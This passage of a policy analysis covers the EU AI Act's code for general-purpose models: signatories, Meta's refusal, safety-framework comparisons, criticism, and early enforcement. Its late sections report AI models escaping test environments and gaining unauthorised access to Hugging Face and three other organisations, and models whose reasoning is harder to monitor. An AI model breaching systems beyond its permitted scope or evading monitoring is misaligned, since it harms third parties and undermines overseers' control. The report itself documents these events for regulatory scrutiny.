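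The industry already had precedents for the measures, however. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that bear on the measures in the safety section of the third draft. That draft had sixteen safety commitments, compared with ten in the final text. Such precedents help show that the measures are workable, but a common practice is not necessarily a legal duty.

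### Openly released models

Meta could have objected more specifically that the Code is hard to apply to openly released models. Its safety framework of July 2025 committed it to releasing models openly for anyone to download and run. The Code expects safeguards throughout a model's life, monitoring after release and, if the risk becomes unacceptable, restriction or withdrawal. A developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. According to the Future of Life Institute, the safeguards Meta listed as examples included misuse filters and blocking by location. Neither works on a copy that someone runs on their own computer.

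The Code makes some allowance for open models, because its security measures apply only to parameters that a company has not released. But the developer of a powerful open model must judge the risk acceptable before release, and has far less chance to correct a mistake afterwards than a company that runs its model on its own servers.

This is a real difficulty, but it counts more against Article 55 than against the Code. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties but makes no such exception for systemic risk. Mistral, also known for open models, signed in full. Kaplan's reported statement does not mention open release, and Meta's commitment to open release was already weakening. On 30 July 2025, twelve days after the refusal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source", as the Future of Life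 Institute records.

### The request for a delay

More than 110 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, had called for a two-year pause in enforcing the AI Act, according to Particle News' *Meta Rejects EU Voluntary AI Code Ahead of August 2 Enforcement*. Kaplan also said Meta shared their concern that "over-reach" would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hurt companies hoping to build on it.

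These companies' request for a delay gives little support to a refusal to sign. They wanted more time under the Act as a whole, and many of them make industrial products, so the rules for high-risk systems probably mattered more to them than the duties of model developers. Press reports listed Mistral among the companies asking for a delay, yet it was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. A company can want a law to start later and still want a clear way to comply once it does. The July 2026 amendments delayed only the rules for high-risk systems.

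### Who has signed

| Company | Choice | Announced | Stated reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Full | By 11 July 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | Full | 11 July 2025 | Fits its existing safety practices; wants simple rules and growth in Europe |
| Meta | Refused | 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainty; measures far beyond the Act |
| Anthropic | Full | 21 July 2025 | Transparency, continuity with its own policy, flexible rules, European growth |
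| Microsoft | Full | "Likely" in July; on the list by 1 August 2025 | – |
| Google | Full | 30 July 2025 | Hopes for access to AI tools; worries about copyright, delay and trade secrets |
| xAI | Safety and security only | 31 July 2025 | Supports AI safety; calls copyright provisions over-reach |

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 companies on the first list. By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. The Commission's page gives no reason for the drop. All the larger companies that Euronews mentioned, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, are still on the list. The other signatories include several smaller European developers, such as Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and Pleias.

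Meta has still not signed the general-purpose Code. In July 2026 it signed the EU's code on transparency, and Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signing as part of Meta's work on labelling AI-generated content. That code covers a separate duty, under Article 50 of the Act. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days as it signs EU* (2026) points out that a company can accept it and reject the general-purpose Code without contradiction.

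No major Chinese developer has signed either, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Not signing does not by itself put them in breach, since the duties apply only to models that a company places on the EU market, and a company that does so can comply by other means.

### Signatures and safety practice

Companies' decisions on signing only partly matched the grades their safety frameworks received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed in full, each received a C+. xAI and Meta both received a D+, although xAI had signed the chapter that requires such a framework and Meta had signed nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had no public framework, received an F.

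The institute also compared the companies' documents with the Code's measures, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. xAI had published its framework on 20 August, three weeks after announcing that it would sign. The institute found no oversight body in it, no mention of audits and no explicit account of how the company decides whether to release a model. xAI argued that a model's expected benefits might outweigh a risk that a benchmark had revealed. Meta's framework also left out audits and did not identify the leaders in charge, but it described a process in which they could approve a release, order more tests or stop the release.

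On some points Meta was ahead of the full signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute, it planned to hold workshops with experts to find new catastrophic risks and then design tests for them, a step missing from Anthropic's policy. Google's framework covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's and Meta's left out, but it contained no channel for staff to report concerns. Z.ai, which has not signed, had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model passed its threshold for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that case.

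The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta predate their decisions on the code, so they show how prepared each company was to sign but can't show what signing changed. The comparison also covers only public documents.

OpenAI and Meta have both since moved closer to the Code. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). In April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The main gap in its coverage of the Code's four compulsory risks is harmful manipulation. Meta also published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which sets out the test results behind its decision to launch that model.

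The mandatory training summaries allow a more direct comparison because signatories and non-signatories fill in the same form. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Meta, xAI and OpenAI had answered all six questions about the types of data they used, while Google, a full signatory, had answered three. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through these summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Most of the large Western developers had signed the code more than seven months earlier.

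## How the Code was received and what enforcement has shown

The drafters of the safety and security chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online edition. They were judging their own work, but the claim is believable because the alternatives are few and weak. Companies' own safety frameworks score poorly in outside assessments, and the US state laws that have passed mostly follow existing industry practice. Critics outside the industry mainly object to how much the Code lets the companies it covers decide for themselves.

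### Rights holders and civil society

On 30 July 2025 a coalition of European rights holders' organisations, including GESAC, which represents societies of authors and composers, published a joint statement on the copyright rules. The coalition was dissatisfied with the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries, and argued that the Commission had largely ignored its comments, to the benefit of AI developers.

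One answer to demands for stronger rights is that a voluntary code cannot give rights holders more than EU copyright law does, and xAI and Google thought the chapter already went too far. This doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, because the Act requires a sufficiently detailed summary of training content. A year later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had supplied only sketchy summaries or none.

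The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected to how the Code treated fundamental rights. The third draft, from March 2025, had moved risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that companies could choose to consider. The final text requires signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides whether the risks it finds are systemic.

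The case for this approach rests on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A hiring tool can discriminate without using a frontier model, and the Act covers such tools under its separate rules for high-risk systems. But those rules, which this approach relies on to address such harms, will not apply before December 2027.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, argued that leading model developers had privileged access to the drafting process, including dedicated workshops with the experts in charge. The Commission consulted widely, but some participants could still have had more access than others. The final text is better evidence of the developers' influence, and it is mixed. It kept measures that companies had reason to dislike, such as independent evaluation and unredacted reports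 to the regulator, but it also let signatories make the initial decision about whether the public needs to see even a summary of those reports.

### Relying on what companies report

The AI Office learns most of what it knows about a model from the company that built it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to more documents will not fix this, because companies also decide what counts as relevant and how much justification is enough. Many of those decisions look technical but are judgements about which mistakes matter more.

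In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model sometimes refused dangerous requests, so it was unclear whether it could have carried them out. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss a dangerous one. Martino Lena considers that choice defensible, but nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as a choice. OpenAI also released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Another example is Anthropic, which did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

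Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and why. They could still decide as they liked, but the AI Office could compare their decisions and ask any company whose decisions differed markedly from the others' to explain them.

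The existing Code already provides part of the remedy, because signatories must justify their risk tiers in writing. Since August 2026 the AI Office can also test models itself, though its resources for this are modest. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, while Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's staff, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be especially useful against the problem Martino Lena describes, since a company's employees can use it to report decisions that the company has left out of its documents.

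### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also discuss the Code's many open terms with the regulator in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that joining is optional and that, according to the European Commission, most signatories have joined. Anthropic is therefore likely to be a member, but its signature does not establish this. The Commission keeps the list of members in the Taskforce's Vademecum, which also contains the rules of procedure.

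The Taskforce raises the same worry for critics of company influence as the drafting did, because the supervised companies help interpret their own commitments. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, which limits the companies' influence. Civil society has a separate body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum. In November 2026 its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement at the same meeting.

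### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. These are formal demands that a provider must answer. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. It fits Euractiv's report of 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Some later accounts place the first requests in September or October.

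Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv. For the most advanced models, the Commission wanted to know:

- how the company protects the model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
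- how it monitors use of the model after release.

The Commission sent its separate copyright questions to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine for not replying.

The requests are a first test of how much signing the Code benefits a provider. The European Commission had promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, but she did not mention signatures. The Commission also chose which companies to send the copyright questions based on their conduct, and a signatory could still have failed to publish its summary.

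Signing may have helped indirectly, since a company that has signed has more occasions to talk to the AI Office. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies since identified as recipients of requests, had both signed in full, and nothing public shows that the AI Office asked signatories fewer or gentler questions. A proper comparison is impossible because Virkkunen did not name the other recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer Euractiv's enquiries.

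One of the questions concerns access for outside evaluators, which is in the Code but not in Article 55, so the AI Office appears to be using the Code to decide what to ask. This gives signatories the predictability they were promised, since Anthropic could have prepared most of its answers from its existing commitments. If Meta received the same questions, that would lend some support to its fear that the Code would become the standard for everyone. However, Mätzler says the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its chapters "another way", which leaves them an alternative to signing.

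### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of three incidents, which the company found after examining 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, although other reports mention only one model. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner about how isolated the tests were. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and informed the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July.

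Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000. That figure measures how rare the failures were, not how much harm they did. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a failure of procedure. They could still fall under the Code, because much of it is about procedure and loss of control is one of the four risks every signatory must assess.

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic reported the incidents to the AI Office under the Code. The notices in Faisal's summary went to the testing partner and the three organisations. Euractiv reported in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Incident reports are confidential, so the lack of similar news coverage about Anthropic is weak evidence that it did not file one. If the incidents counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and Anthropic had reason to suspect one by 23 July, the Code's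 five-day reporting limit would have expired on 28 July.

The Commission first responded on 31 July, two days before its powers began, when senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

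On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests for information to the two companies. Both had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests in Dublin the same day without naming the recipients. She listed the same subjects as in August, namely security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, so she was probably describing the August requests, although some reports give 14 October as the date the AI Office sent them.

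By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. In a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, a spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions cover much more than the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure. They also show that, four months after the incidents, full signatories' cooperation had not yet given the AI Office the basic facts it wanted.

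### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission may have no power to act on these incidents. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks the Act's drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

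A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a broader theory that Bloomberg heard from people familiar with the matter, in which the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the fault lies in the testing itself, where the official had said the Commission would not enforce the Act.

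The text of the Act supports each side in part. Scannell's reading follows the plain words of the exemption. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, that reference to development would have very little effect. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accident, so it supports the Commission less than it first appears to.

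The facts differ between the two companies, and this may matter as much as the theory. Hugging Face operates worldwide and the breach affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews. The Commission was still asking in November where the incidents had affected the EU, and public accounts do not show that Anthropic's three organisations are there. If none of them has a link to the EU market, the official's theory would not apply to Anthropic.

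The exemption may not apply to all three Anthropic models. It covers testing before a model goes on the market, and Faisal describes only one of the three as unreleased. If Claude Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on the EU market when its test went wrong, Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for that model in the same way.

The Code is much clearer than the Act about this period, because its test of acceptable risk also covers development. Anthropic accepted this when it signed. A company that hadn't signed could argue to the AI Office that the EU had no authority over the company's tests. Anthropic can make the same legal argument, but it would be disputing the regulator's authority over work it had promised to manage under the Code.

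Breaking such a promise is not grounds for a fine, so if a court read Article 2(8) as Scannell does, Anthropic's commitments on development would remain voluntary. The Commission could then best use the Code as evidence of what Article 55 means, though a court would not have to accept that evidence.

Anthropic can also defend itself on timing, because it found and disclosed the incidents in July 2026, before enforcement began and within the year of good faith that the AI Office had promised signatories. Meta, which did not sign, could not have invoked that promise. The promise is one of the few concrete advantages of signing that might matter in this case, though it covers only commitments that a company was still putting into practice. It does not cover what Anthropic has done since 2 August, which may be why the Commission asked how the companies have changed their practices.

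### Calls for verification and the prospect of formal cases

In November 2026 three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information, where necessary, with its other powers, including evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market.

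They also asked the EU to become able to check what companies tell it, such as figures for computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. The incidents support this request. The public knows about Anthropic's three cases because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. An outsider could not have counted the failures in 141,006 test runs, and a company that searched less carefully would have had less to disclose.

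The letter's signatories asked for full enforcement of the Code, but the Code is voluntary, which limits how far it can be enforced. They also said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. That is consistent with the effect on Hugging Face's customers, but the Commission was still establishing where the EU was affected. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed a more direct form of checking, which would place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

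On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them in December or wait until January, according to the sources Stanciuc cites. But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, and the Commission has not found that either broke the law.

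The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules that will apply if the Commission opens a case. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026 and governs both the Commission's evaluations of models and the proceedings that can end in a fine. The Commission can appoint independent experts and specify the technical means a company must use to give access to a model. The company can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. Anthropic would then have its first formal opportunity to argue that the research exemption covers its tests, and the Commission would have to state which interpretation of the Act it is relying on.
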